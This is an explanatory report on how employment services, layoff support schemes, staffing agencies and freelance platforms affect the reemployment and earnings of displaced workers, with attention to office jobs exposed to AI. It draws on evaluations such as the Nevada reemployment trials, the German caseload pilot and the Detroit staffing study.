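Some workers lose pay that was tied to their old employer, such as a union wage, raises that came with seniority, or pay for skills that suited one firm. In Pennsylvania, manufacturing workers who found jobs in the same narrowly defined industry still earned 20 percent less than expected six years later. No intermediary can transfer seniority or knowledge of one firm's systems. It could steer people toward employers that pay well, but those jobs attract many applicants, and placing one person may shut out another. Economists also disagree about what causes the losses. The Cleveland Fed paper *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?* (2014) argues that skills specific to a firm can't be the whole explanation, and cites several studies that question whether job loss itself causes large, lasting losses.

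Displaced workers' occupational skills also lose value, and Braxton and Taska's estimate mostly reflects this loss. An adviser or a recommendation tool could point someone to an occupation where their old skills still pay, but it can't teach them new ones, as training programs are meant to.

Finally, people move to lower-paid work. Manufacturing workers who left the sector after a mass layoff in Pennsylvania lost 38 percent of their expected earnings, about twice as much as those who found another manufacturing job. Part of this gap may exist because people left manufacturing only after failing to find a good job in it. Better information about openings could help some of them avoid this loss. But a service that measures its success by how quickly it places people may push them into the first job available and make the loss larger.

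Displaced workers' losses depend partly on local demand for labor. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers displaced around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was very high, lost about $700 a quarter more in the long run than those displaced around Philadelphia. But the researchers estimated that average long-term losses would have fallen by only 30 percent if the economy throughout Pennsylvania had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

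### How AI differs

The displaced workers in the Pennsylvania study mostly held different jobs from the office workers AI may displace. Three-quarters came from manufacturing, and more than three-quarters were men. Five years after separation, annual earnings losses ranged from about $2,500 for workers from finance and services to $11,200 for those from the metals industry, so the 25 percent average loss may overstate what office workers would lose.

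The kinds of jobs open to displaced workers may matter more than how quickly they are matched to them. Some of the young women who could no longer become telephone operators went into typing and secretarial work instead, but clerical jobs are now among the most exposed to AI. One economic model, summarized in National Affairs' *Real Work*, predicts that AI will favor occupations with less education, lower pay and more men, the reverse of past trends. If so, many displaced office workers would have to take a pay cut to move into growing occupations, even with faster matching.

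AI may also spread differently from dial telephones. Each exchange switched over in minutes, but preparation took two to three years, so the company knew well in advance which operators it would no longer need. The technology took almost 60 years to reach the whole Bell network, and meanwhile displaced operators could look for the same job in another city. Companies everywhere can buy the same AI software at once, so moving may help less. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that most occupations now at risk will change more slowly than telephone operation did, which would give young people time to choose other careers. So far employers have mostly cut hiring, and unlike the operators, the graduates they don't hire get no advance notice.

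AI also reaches more of the economy than automatic telephone switching did. Telephone operators were about 2 percent of working women in 1920. Today, about 23 percent of the American labor force is in occupations where AI could speed up more than half of the tasks. Most of those jobs won't disappear, but it is harder for an intermediary to move people out of a shrinking occupation if similar occupations are also hiring less.

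Bessen and colleagues found that automation cost Dutch workers a month's pay, but they found no comparable losses when firms invested in computers. AI that helps people with their work may affect them as computers did, while AI that takes over whole tasks is closer to automation.

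## Do public employment services and layoff support speed the return to work?

Public employment services that call new claimants to an early interview usually get them off benefits sooner. In the better trials, they also raise employment, typically by one to four percentage points. Part of this effect comes from the advice and part from having to attend, and economists have only partly separated the two. The evidence is weaker for support that begins before a job ends, despite its good reputation.

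### From registration to sanctions

Most services take job seekers through a similar sequence, in which each step could raise the job-finding rate for a different reason.

The sequence starts with registration, which people usually need to claim benefits. German workers must register as soon as possible after learning of a layoff, or three months before a temporary job ends, as Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) explain in *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* Some can therefore look for work while they still have a salary.

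The next step is an interview. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2025), in *Rhode Island Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program Evaluation*, describe how Rhode Island ran these interviews in 2022 and 2023. A letter told claimants to meet a job coach within 18 days. The coach checked that they were entitled to benefits, discussed their skills and career goals, showed them how to use the state's job site, helped with their résumés and often ran a practice interview. People from declining industries could take a skills assessment meant to point them to sectors with more openings. These interviews can correct mistakes in how people search and may prompt some people to start searching sooner.

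Advisers may also refer job seekers to particular vacancies. A referral helps if the job seeker did not know about the job or if the employer trusts the service's judgment, but it does little for someone who already reads the same listings.

The service then monitors the search. Claimants in Rhode Island had to keep a record of their applications and bring 30 days of evidence to a second meeting. Monitoring should make people who search little search more, but it can also change how people search. Hainmueller and colleagues cite van den Berg and van der Klaauw (2006) as suggesting that job seekers do less informal searching when caseworkers monitor their formal applications.

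Finally, people who don't comply can lose their benefits. Every Monday Rhode Island listed the claimants who had missed their deadline, and by Wednesday it had stopped their payments until they attended. Sanctions make unemployment harder, both for those who lose money and for those who comply for fear of losing it. Some may respond by finding work sooner. Others may take a worse job or stop looking, neither of which would count as absorbing a job shock.

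### Average effects across programs

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 207 evaluations of active labor market policies, about half of them from German-speaking and Nordic countries. Job search assistance, which included monitoring, raised participants' employment by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the first year after the program, 2.0 points in the second and 1.1 points after that. Training raised it by 2.0, 6.6 and 6.7 points over the same periods. People in training often stop applying for jobs, so training delays their return to work before it helps. Search assistance prompts people to look for work but teaches them few lasting skills.

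The averages for job search assistance are shaky because they rest on 16 estimates for the first year and only seven for the long run. The comparison may also make training look better than it is, because about half of the job search estimates came from randomized trials, against 13 percent of the training estimates. In the raw averages, effects shrank over time in randomized trials and grew in other studies. Card and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of study after adjusting for the type of program and participant, but the raw difference is still a reason to be cautious about training's long-run advantage.

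These figures may also understate how much job search assistance speeds up hiring. If a service got everyone hired two weeks earlier and changed nothing else, the employment rate a year later would be almost the same as without it. On the other hand, the studies don't account for crowding out.

They also found that programs did better in recessions, particularly short ones, and that job search assistance appeared to help disadvantaged people more than ordinary benefit claimants. Office workers who have lost steady jobs are usually ordinary claimants, so this assistance may help them less.

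### Reemployment interviews in the United States

The United States spends less than 0.1 percent of its national income on active labor market policy, compared with an average of 0.41 percent across the rich countries covered by the OECD's *Employment services*. Yet it has run many of the best experiments on these policies, because states can choose by lottery which benefit claimants to call in for interviews. The federal government still pays for the interviews, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 13-26* (2026) invited states to apply for the latest round of grants in July.

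Nevada ran the trial that shaped the current program. From July to December 2009, when state unemployment averaged over 12 percent, it randomly selected about 15 percent of eligible new claimants each week and required them to attend one meeting, usually in the second to fourth week of their claim. At the meeting, staff reviewed whether each person was looking for work and gave them a skills assessment, a search plan, résumé help and referrals to employers. At the time, no other state required both the review and the counseling.

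*Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance* (Manoli, Michaelides and Patel, 2018) followed the claimants through tax records for eight years. In 2010, about 70 percent of the comparison group had a wage job at some point, and the program raised the share among its claimants by 4.2 points. The gap narrowed to 2.8 points by 2014 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero after that. The program raised earnings by $2,273, or about 15 percent, in 2010 and by $18,879 over the eight years. It cost about $201 a person and reduced benefit payments by $808 in the first year.

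These returns are large for one meeting, and there is reason for caution because the two groups already differed somewhat before the program in age, tax filing status and past benefit receipt. Manoli and colleagues reweighted the data to remove these differences, which gave no weight to 48 percent of the comparison group and 26 percent of the people called in. But Nevada later ran a second trial with about 91,000 claimants. According to the evidence summary *Nevada's Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program* (2023), the two trials found earnings gains of 13 to 18 percent over 1.5 to 5 years.

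The effects were much smaller in Rhode Island. Li and colleagues compared 11,700 claimants whom the state selected at random for its program between February 2022 and September 2023 with 11,849 who were not selected. The selected group spent 1.99 fewer weeks (11.5 percent) on benefits over the following year and a half. Their reemployment rate was 1.47 percentage points higher, and their annual wages were $1,153 (3.5 percent) higher. The wage average includes people without work as zeros, so part of the increase reflects more people working. It also excludes wages from jobs in other states, though nearly 16 percent of Rhode Island's workers commute across the border. The state saved about $7.9 million in benefits and spent $2.99 million on the program.

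Some people leave benefits without a job, so trials that measure only time on benefits can't settle whether these services speed the return to work. Michaelides, Mueser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Iowa RCM/RESEA Program*, found that regular meetings throughout a claim significantly reduced the time Iowans spent on benefits. In Wisconsin, a compulsory second session reduced benefit receipt further than the first had. The evidence from Missouri is more useful because it also covers employment and earnings. Mueser, Michaelides and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Missouri's Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program*, found significant gains in both over three quarters, as well as shorter claims.

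Li and colleagues counted 19 studies of this type of program with strong causal evidence in the federal clearinghouse. Only nine showed gains in employment and seven in earnings. Most of the 19 tested an earlier version of the interviews, which put more weight on checking eligibility and less on helping people find work.

The recent trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when employers were hiring more freely than they are now. The Nevada results suggest that interviews can work when jobs are scarce, but crowding out is also most likely then, and Manoli and colleagues could not test for it.

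### Advice or pressure?

A claimant who receives the letter may stop claiming before the meeting because they have found work or don't want to attend. The counseling can't have caused this, since it hasn't happened yet, but a claimant who stops soon after the meeting may have used the advice. Michaelides and Mueser (2017), in *Are Reemployment Services Effective?*, used this timing to separate the effect of being called to a meeting from the effect of counseling in Nevada, and found both. More people in the program left benefits before the meeting and also afterward, when they had no further meetings to avoid.

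Of the 4,673 people Nevada called in, under 2 percent lost benefits as a penalty, 52 for missing the meeting without a good reason and 34 for failing the review. About 80 percent attended and received counseling. If pressure mattered, it worked mostly through the threat of losing benefits.

An earlier experiment in Kentucky pointed more toward pressure. In 2003 Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues reported that compulsory services shortened claims by about 2.2 weeks and raised earnings by more than $1,000. Most of the effect came from people who left benefits early, often before they had received any services. But pressure alone may not be enough to get people jobs. In the 2009 recession, three state programs that relied on monitoring and referrals got young claimants off benefits but had minimal effects on their employment or earnings. A fourth program, which combined monitoring with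 compulsory counseling, clearly raised both employment and earnings.

Rhode Island's trial shows how hard it is to separate the effect of coaching from the effect of requiring it. The state offered the same coaching to anyone who wanted it, so the trial compared people who had to attend with people who could choose to. It measured the effect of the requirement, including the effect of any advice that people would not otherwise have sought. A trial across four states doesn't settle the question either. According to *Evaluation of Impacts of the Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment (REA) Program* (Klerman, Saunders and colleagues, 2020), the trial's evidence doesn't show whether more intensive help would raise earnings more.

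Pressure and advice can have opposite effects on the next job. Using Swiss records, Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours found in 2013 that warnings and benefit cuts both made people find work faster, but also made more people leave the labor force. Both lowered pay in the next job, and cuts also shortened the time people kept it, so that on balance a sanctioned person's later income fell. Speeding up the search in this way could make matters worse for displaced workers whose main loss is years of lower pay. Nevada's interviews, which combined counseling with light enforcement, seem to have avoided this problem on average.

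### Who gains and who may lose

Most evaluations cover everyone who claims benefits, including people with short work histories and people waiting for their old employer to call them back. Few report results for displaced workers alone. The evaluation of the Nevada program comes closer than most, because the program excluded anyone with a date to return to their old job.

An experiment in Washington State in 1986 and 1987 evaluated the work test, the rule that claimants must show they are searching for work. Lachowska, Meral and Woodbury (2015) added nine years of wage records and found that the rule made little long-term difference to claimants as a whole. However, those who had lost their jobs permanently found work sooner, earned more and stayed longer with their next employer. People on temporary layoff had a job to go back to, so requiring them to search could do little for them. An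 average over all claimants may therefore understate the rule's effect on displaced workers.

The effect also varies among people who have permanently lost their jobs. Manoli and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how the program affected different kinds of people, and they estimated a negative long-run effect on employment for about 40 percent of the Nevada sample. People with low employment rates gained the most, while those with high rates lost the most. The people with estimated losses also became more likely to receive disability benefits.

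Their explanation is that counseling changes where people look. An adviser who wants a quick result may encourage someone to consider jobs outside their old field. That's good advice for a person from a declining industry who knows little about other sectors, but it may lead someone whose skills are in demand to a worse match that doesn't last. The explanation is plausible, though the estimates are for groups that a computer picked out after the fact, so they are less reliable than the overall average.

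A broader job search could help or harm people displaced by AI. Many accountants and software developers have worked steadily for years, like the claimants whom the program seems to have harmed. But if employers have stopped hiring in their field, they resemble the workers from declining industries whom a broader search should help. An adviser would often struggle to tell which group a worker resembles more.

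Advisers also have to decide whom to call. Before 2020, Rhode Island used a statistical formula to select claimants likely to use up their benefits, and it tended to pick highly educated people. Those selected seemed to do worse than others, perhaps because they could afford to search for longer. A lottery later replaced the formula and revealed the gains from being called.

### Caseworkers and caseloads

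Swedish caseworkers differed greatly in how often their clients returned to regular work, according to a study by Lagerström (2011) cited by Hainmueller and colleagues. They also cite Swiss research by Behncke and colleagues (2010), which found that clients were more likely to find work if their caseworker took a less cooperative and harmonious approach. The Swiss result fits the evidence on pressure, but it doesn't show how good the jobs were.

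Caseworkers are hard to compare because they may have different kinds of clients, so Amelie Schiprowski (2020) studied unplanned absences, such as sick days, among Swiss caseworkers. People who lost an early meeting because of an absence stayed unemployed about ten days, or 5 percent, longer. The delay was twice as long when the absent caseworker was among the most effective third, and there was no delay when the caseworker was among the least effective third. Meetings seem to do little unless the caseworker is effective.

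Caseworkers with fewer clients can also give each one more time. In 2007 the German federal employment agency tested smaller caseloads by hiring 490 extra caseworkers for 14 of its 779 local offices. The number of benefit recipients per caseworker fell to about 40, compared with about 100 elsewhere. The share of unemployed people who found regular, unsubsidized work each month rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, or 11 to 15 percent.

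The agency chose the offices to cover a range of regions and labor markets and to have room for more staff, rather than choosing at random. Hainmueller and colleagues compared the 14 offices with similar ones and found that reemployment rates in the two groups had moved together for the two years before the pilot. This makes it less likely that the chosen offices had a hidden advantage, but officials may still have favored offices they expected to do well.

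The pilot changed more than caseloads. The pilot offices had new targets for getting people back to work, and at least 30 percent of their caseworkers had to concentrate on finding vacancies at local firms, compared with about 20 percent elsewhere. They also imposed more sanctions and registered more new vacancies. The results therefore combine the effects of more help, more pressure and more contact with employers. Contact with employers may be valuable in a weak labor market, because it is the only part of the service that could bring in jobs that employers had not advertised.

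In an earlier version of the study, Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues (2011) also calculated that savings on benefits covered the cost of the extra staff after about ten months. Outcomes at neighboring offices did not worsen, and they may have improved because all offices could see the new vacancies. This is some evidence against crowding out, but it does not cover job seekers within the pilot areas who were not clients of the agency.

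A rise of 11 to 15 percent in job finding is several times the 2 percent used in the earlier calculation. With the same starting figures, it would lower unemployment from 4.8 percent to between 4.2 and 4.3 percent. That assumes every unemployed person gains equally and nobody else loses out, but the German service mainly counseled people entitled to unemployment insurance. German unemployment was also falling quickly when the pilot began, so there were jobs for caseworkers to find.

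Most of the new caseworkers came from the private sector or straight from university, had never worked in an employment office and trained for only four to 12 weeks, which is encouraging for any service that needs to grow quickly.

### Public or private counseling

Governments often pay private firms to counsel job seekers, hoping they will be more flexible or cheaper. France tested this with a large randomized trial that began in 2007. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand reported in 2014 that intensive counseling, whether from the public employment service or private contractors, got people into work faster than the usual light support. But the public program had about twice the effect of the private one, at least in the first six months.

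The way contractors were paid may help explain the difference. They received part of their fee when they enrolled a job seeker and the rest only if that person found lasting work, so a firm could make money by enrolling many people and spending little on each. Private providers were also newer to this kind of counseling. Behaghel and colleagues compared particular firms under a particular contract, so their result does not prove that public provision is always better.

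Governments have drawn different lessons about contracting out. According to the OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026), Sweden expanded it in 2019 and cut it back in 2025, while Denmark is giving private providers more room this year. The brief concludes that contracting out works only where governments hold providers to account, pay for outcomes and share data with them. A public service might still turn to contractors if a sudden rise in layoffs fills its own offices. The alternative would then be no counseling at all, and the French contractors did some good compared with that.

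### Support that starts before the job ends

Unemployment offices usually meet people after they have lost their jobs. Several countries have schemes specifically for displaced workers that reach them earlier.

| Scheme | Who pays | When help starts | What workers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish job security councils | Employers, through payroll contributions agreed with unions | Often during the notice period | Personal coaching and some training |
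| German transfer companies | The federal employment agency and the old employer | When the old job ends | Up to a year of partial pay, with counseling and short courses |
| Austrian Steel Foundation | Steel firms, their workers and the state | When workers leave the steel firm | Career guidance and long training courses |
| US rapid response | The federal government, through the states | After an employer announces a large layoff | Sessions on benefits, job search and training |
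| Outplacement | The old employer | Usually around the layoff | Coaching and help with applications |

Sweden's councils have the best reputation. Employers and unions set up the first ones in the 1970s, and advisers contact workers as soon as they know who will lose their job. The councils report that most of their clients soon find work, but most displaced workers who get no help from a council do too.

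The most careful evaluation found no sign that layoff support speeds the return to work. Josefine Andersson, an economist at Uppsala University, studied the council for blue-collar workers, which helps only people who have been with their employer for a minimum period. She compared people laid off just after they qualified with people laid off just before. The council's help had no detectable effect on whether they became unemployed, how long they were unemployed or how much they earned, though it did seem to make their next job last longer. Her method measures the effect only on people with short tenure, who usually lose least in a layoff. An early start may matter more to someone who has spent 20 years at one firm.

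In Germany, a firm that is cutting jobs can offer its workers a contract of up to 12 months with a transfer company instead of immediate unemployment. The workers keep part of their income and look for a new job while they are formally employed. An evaluation that the government commissioned after its labor market reforms of the early 2000s found no clear advantage over the ordinary public employment service. Workers who join often give up their right to challenge the dismissal, so the schemes may be worthwhile for avoiding conflict even if they don't speed up job finding.

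The Austrian Steel Foundation has the most positive results. The state-owned steel industry set it up in 1987 as it shed thousands of jobs. The firms helped pay for it, as did workers who kept their jobs, through a small deduction from their wages. Participants could spend several years in training. Rudolf Winter-Ebmer reported in 2001 that they had better employment prospects and higher wages than comparable workers, and that the wage gains lasted for at least five years. But workers chose whether to join, and more ambitious workers may have been more likely to do so. The gains may also have come from the training rather than the early start, so the results are better evidence about retraining than about placement.

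The American schemes have less evidence behind them. State rapid response teams visit employers that have announced large layoffs and tell workers what help is available, but they leave most of the work to the ordinary employment service. Employers also buy outplacement from firms such as Challenger, Gray & Christmas, often for managers and professionals. Neither scheme has been tested in trials comparable to those of the reemployment interviews. Outplacement firms can report how quickly their clients find work, but many of those clients would have found jobs quickly without help.

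Public services are also beginning to help people who still have a job but may lose it, and the OECD lists reforms in Estonia, Lithuania and Poland as examples. Early support suits employers that plan cuts years ahead, as Procter & Gamble does with its target for 2030. It is harder to deliver when a company lets a few people go at a time while it reorganizes around new software. American law requires 60 days' notice only for plant closures and large layoffs at firms with at least 100 employees, so many workers let go this way would get no warning and no visit from a rapid response team.

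## Do staffing agencies and freelance platforms lead to lasting work?

Temporary help agencies and freelance platforms can get people into paid work within days, but there is little good evidence that this work leads to a lasting job. The strongest American study found that agency placements did not raise later employment and may have lowered earnings, although several European studies found better results. Demand on freelance platforms has fallen most for work that AI does well, so these platforms are an unreliable fallback for people who lose office jobs.

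How long the new jobs last matters a great deal. In the earlier example, 30 percent of unemployed people find work each month and unemployment settles at 4.8 percent. Suppose agencies place another 5 percent of unemployed people each month. If those jobs last as long as any others, unemployment falls to 4.1 percent. If they are three-month assignments, after which everyone goes back to looking for work, it falls only to 4.7 percent.

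### How a temporary help agency works

A firm that needs a bookkeeper for six weeks asks a staffing agency, which sends someone from its files. The agency is the legal employer and pays the wages, payroll taxes and insurance, while the client directs the daily work and pays the agency by the hour. At a 50 percent markup, which is within the usual range, the client pays $30 an hour for a worker who earns $20. The $10 difference covers taxes, insurance, recruitment and the agency's profit.

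A staffing agency's client can end an assignment with a phone call or offer the worker a permanent job, which agencies call conversion. Agencies usually charge the client a fee for conversion, or waive it once the client has paid for enough hours. An assignment therefore lets an employer try a worker with little commitment, which may persuade it to try someone it would not have hired outright.

Most American agencies also offer free computer training, although in standard economic theory employers don't pay to teach skills that workers can take to a better job elsewhere. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?* (2001), Autor argued that agencies use the training to find out which workers are good. Able people sign up because they expect it to lead to better pay, while less able people expect to gain little and don't bother. The agency learns how capable its trainees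 are before other employers do, so for a while it can pay them less than they are worth to clients. Competition between agencies limits this profit.

Autor's data fit the theory. Agencies that offered training attracted more able workers but paid them less afterward. He concluded that agencies sell clients information about workers as well as their labor. That information is most useful when an employer knows little else about a candidate, such as a new graduate or someone returning to work after several years, and less useful for an accountant with 15 years of references. Employers can also now buy AI screening tools, which may reduce what they will pay an agency to screen candidates.

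### A buffer for firms or for workers?

Client firms use agency workers to adjust to changes in demand. A firm can take on 20 temps in a busy season and drop them in a slow one without paying severance or laying off its own staff. Workers can use an agency job to limit their loss of income while they look for something better. These two uses can conflict, because the firm gets its flexibility by passing the risk of falling demand to the agency's workers.

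Employers seem to want this flexibility now. Yosif (2026), chief economist of the American Staffing Association, wrote that firms are turning to temporary workers to limit costs and avoid hiring too many people in an uncertain economy. He has an interest in promoting temporary work, but even he argues that temporary workers will need strong safety nets between contracts.

AI may add to the demand for temps. A company that doesn't know how much of its paperwork AI will handle next year has a good reason to fill a vacancy with a temp. Displaced workers could find these jobs fairly easily, but the jobs would be among the first cut once AI could do the work.

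### The Detroit study

The Portuguese study showed that people who take agency jobs differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to compare their outcomes. Autor and Houseman (2010), in *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, addressed this problem by studying Detroit's welfare-to-work program.

The city paid nonprofit and public organizations, called contractors, to find jobs for welfare recipients. Where a district had two or three contractors, the city assigned new participants to each in turn. The contractor a person got therefore depended on the date they applied, which made the assignment effectively random. Autor and Houseman compared participants' sex, race, age and work history across contractors and found no more differences than chance would produce.

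All the contractors gave a week of orientation and then pushed people into jobs as fast as possible, but some sent many more of their clients to temporary help agencies than others. The most likely reason is that contractors could not see their clients' later wage records, so nobody knew which kind of job was better.

The study covered 37,161 spells in the program between late 1999 and early 2003. Just under half led to a job, and about one in five of those jobs involved an agency. The agency jobs looked slightly better at first, paying an average of $287 a week compared with $252 for direct-hire jobs. Autor and Houseman then used state wage records to follow participants from the second to the eighth quarter after they entered the program.

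They used the differences between contractors much as a researcher uses the invitation in an encouragement design. Suppose two contractors in a district place the same share of clients with agencies, but one places 40 percent in direct-hire jobs and the other 30 percent. If the first contractor's clients are later 1.5 percentage points more likely to be working, the estimated effect of a direct-hire job is 1.5 divided by 0.10, or 15 points. They estimated the effect of an agency job in the same way, by comparing contractors that differ in their use of agencies.

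The table shows results from this method and from an ordinary comparison that adjusts only for participants' background and work history. Every figure is relative to getting no job through the program.

| Type of job | Quarterly earnings, ordinary comparison | Employment, ordinary comparison | Quarterly earnings, using contractor assignment | Employment, using contractor assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
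| Direct hire | +$514 | +14 points | +$493 | +15 points |
| Temporary help agency | +$407 | +13 points | −$235 | −3 points |

In the ordinary comparison, an agency job looks almost as good as a direct-hire job. When the comparison uses contractor assignment instead, the gain from direct-hire jobs hardly changes, at about half of what participants would otherwise have earned, but the gain from agency jobs disappears. The $235 loss is only weakly significant and the employment effect is indistinguishable from zero, so the study doesn't prove that agency jobs did harm. But it rules out an earnings gain of more than about $5 a quarter at the usual level of confidence.

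The difference came from how long people stayed in their jobs. Of the $493 gain from a direct-hire job, $398 came from the longest job the person held during the follow-up. Less than half of the total gain came from the job the participant took during the program. The rest came from later jobs, so direct-hire jobs were the ones that served as stepping stones to later work. Agency jobs made people more likely to work for several employers in the same quarter and cut earnings in their longest job by $310 a quarter. They also led to more agency work, but participants lost more in direct-hire earnings than they gained in agency earnings.

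The contractors that relied on agencies may have been worse at helping people, but this can't easily explain why only direct-hire jobs helped, because contractors that placed many people with agencies also tended to place many directly. The type of work wasn't the reason either. Agencies mostly offered factory jobs, but their placements in other kinds of work also failed to raise earnings.

The estimates apply only to people whose job depended on which contractor they got. Someone who would have taken an agency job anyway, perhaps because they knew a good agency, may have benefited from it. Autor and Houseman suggest that the people most affected by the choice of contractor had few contacts of their own, and so had the most to gain from a stable job. Still, their outcomes are the ones that would change if a public employment service used agencies more or less.

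### Evidence that agency work helps

Most studies that Autor and Houseman reviewed reached the opposite conclusion. For example, Carolyn Heinrich, Peter Mueser and Kenneth Troske studied welfare recipients in Missouri and North Carolina. Over the next two years, those who took agency jobs earned at least 85 percent as much as those who took other jobs, and far more than those who found no work. An ordinary comparison of Detroit workers produces a similar result, so the disagreement probably comes from the method rather than anything peculiar to Detroit.

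The best evidence in favor of agency work comes from Europe. Elke Jahn and Michael Rosholm studied unemployed people in Denmark and reported in 2014 that agency jobs made them considerably more likely to move into regular work, particularly if they were immigrants. Their timing-of-events method tracks how a person's chance of finding regular work changes once they start an agency job. It accounts for fixed differences between people, such as motivation, as long as nobody knows the exact start date far in advance. The effect was larger when the labor market was strong, because firms then used agencies mainly to try out possible recruits.

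In the Netherlands, Marloes de Graaf-Zijl, Gerard van den Berg and Arjan Heyma used the same method and found a smaller benefit. Temporary jobs of all kinds shortened unemployment but did not raise the share of people in regular work a few years later. The temporary wage would still usually help a displaced worker.

*Are Temporary Jobs Stepping Stones or Dead Ends?* (Filomena and Picchio, 2021) reviews 78 findings from 64 articles published since 1990. It classes 32 percent as evidence that temporary jobs lead to stable work, 45 percent as evidence that they are dead ends, and 23 percent as mixed. The review covers fixed-term contracts as well as agency work. Studies of agency and casual jobs were more likely to find dead ends, as were studies done when unemployment was high.

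Studies that dealt with self-selection, particularly those using the timing-of-events method, were more likely to find that agency jobs were stepping stones. In Detroit, by contrast, a better method made agency jobs look worse. A tally of findings also gives small and large studies the same weight and ignores the size of the effects, so the 45 percent doesn't settle the question. Overall, the evidence fits the idea that agency work helps where employers use it to find permanent staff and does little where they use it to avoid hiring any. If so, it will help least in occupations where AI has reduced hiring, because few firms there will have permanent jobs to offer when an assignment ends.

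### Are displaced office workers different?

The people in the Detroit study were very different from a laid-off accountant. About 94 percent were women, 97 percent were Black, and at least 37 percent had not finished high school. They had earned an average of $1,149 a quarter in the two years before entering the program, including quarters without work. Displaced workers with long careers have more to lose, but they have references, former colleagues and usually unemployment benefits to live on while they search.

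These advantages could make agency work either better or worse for them. An accountant's skills are easier to sell, so agencies may offer better assignments, with clients who are considering a permanent hire. But an accountant who spends three months on an assignment has less time to look for a job that matches their experience, and a hurried choice could increase their loss of earnings. Agency work did harm in Detroit by taking the place of better jobs, so it may do less harm to an office worker who would otherwise spend another six months without work.

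The results may carry over better to clerks and young people. A data entry clerk with a few years of experience is closer to the Detroit participants in pay, though perhaps not in work history. New graduates could gain most from an agency's screening. Yosif cites a survey by his association in which 40 percent of temporary workers in 2025 were aged 18 to 29, and he attributes this partly to young people's preference for flexibility. But they may just as well be taking temporary jobs because employers offer so few permanent ones.

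Staffing agencies have traditionally trained and placed office staff, but they can't find a displaced receptionist another reception job if their clients no longer want receptionists.

### Temporary work in 2026

Agency employment has begun to recover after several years of decline. FRED's *All Employees, Temporary Help Services* (2026), which republishes official figures, shows 2,526,000 temporary help jobs in October, up 0.7 percent from 2,507,500 in June, despite declines in July and September.

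The industry's account is more optimistic. In August, Yosif wrote that temporary help had added the second-most jobs among more than 300 industries in 2026 and had grown every month, with a gain of 3,400 jobs in July. Official statisticians have since revised the July figure to a loss of 10,000.

The growth is probably not in the jobs that most displaced office workers would want. StaffingHub, a trade publication for staffing agencies, reported in November that office and clerical staffing hours had fallen 14 percent in a year. Yosif lists construction, transportation, health care, government and professional services among the areas where demand is rising. An accountant or lawyer might find contract work in professional services, but a filing clerk would often have to move into physical work or care. Some of those jobs need long training, which an agency that fills short assignments has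 little reason to pay for.

Staffing agencies can have many openings even when the industry adds few jobs overall, because assignments are short and most openings come from turnover. Far more people pass through the industry in a year than the 2.5 million who work in it at any moment. Agencies could therefore give many displaced workers short-term work, but they would need many more clients offering permanent jobs to place them in lasting work.

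### Freelance platforms

On a freelance platform such as Upwork, a client posts a project, freelancers bid for it, and the platform takes a share of the payment. Clients can use ratings and past projects for some of the screening that an agency would do. The freelancer has no employer. In the United States, someone who loses an agency job may qualify for unemployment benefits, but a freelancer who loses clients usually does not.

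Almost anyone can work through a platform, including graduates whom no firm will hire. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) describes platform work as a safety net for people who have fallen out of ordinary employment, and argues that AI is dismantling it. Uber has warned that driverless taxis could eventually reduce work for drivers who use its platform this way. That matters to office workers too, since driving is one of the few jobs they could start immediately without new skills.

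Freelancers also compete across borders. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh, notes that they rely on customers in wealthier economies and that many more freelancers are looking for projects than there are projects available. A displaced copywriter in Ohio would be bidding against them as well as local competitors. Upwork (2026) reported that the share of skilled American knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in a year. The figure comes from a survey of 2,400 people, and Upwork profits from the idea that freelancing is growing, but if the figure is even roughly right, more people are competing for the available projects.

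### How AI has changed freelance demand

Clients can stop buying freelance work as soon as software does it well enough, so platforms showed the effects of AI early. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied freelancers on Upwork just after ChatGPT came out. Writers got 2 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.2 percent less a month, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. The journal that published the study reported that the best performers lost the most, though *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that high-quality workers' losses were not always statistically significant.

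Demirci and colleagues measured demand directly with 1.4 million job posts on a major platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that is easy to automate fell 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators appeared. Because these declines are relative, growth in the comparison group could explain part of them.

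Ole Teutloff and colleagues reported in 2025 that demand for freelance writing and translation had fallen 20 to 50 percent below its expected trend, while demand for chatbot development had nearly tripled. Freelance work as a whole has not collapsed, but the growth has been in technical skills that few writers and translators have.

AI has also changed which freelancers clients choose. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent. Freelancers' education, job history, profiles and client ratings became about 8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. This is probably because AI narrows the gap between what experts and beginners can produce, so clients give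 more weight to price.

If ratings matter less on freelance platforms, that helps people who have lost office jobs, because new freelancers have no ratings. But a long career is also worth less, and the easiest way to win work is to charge little.

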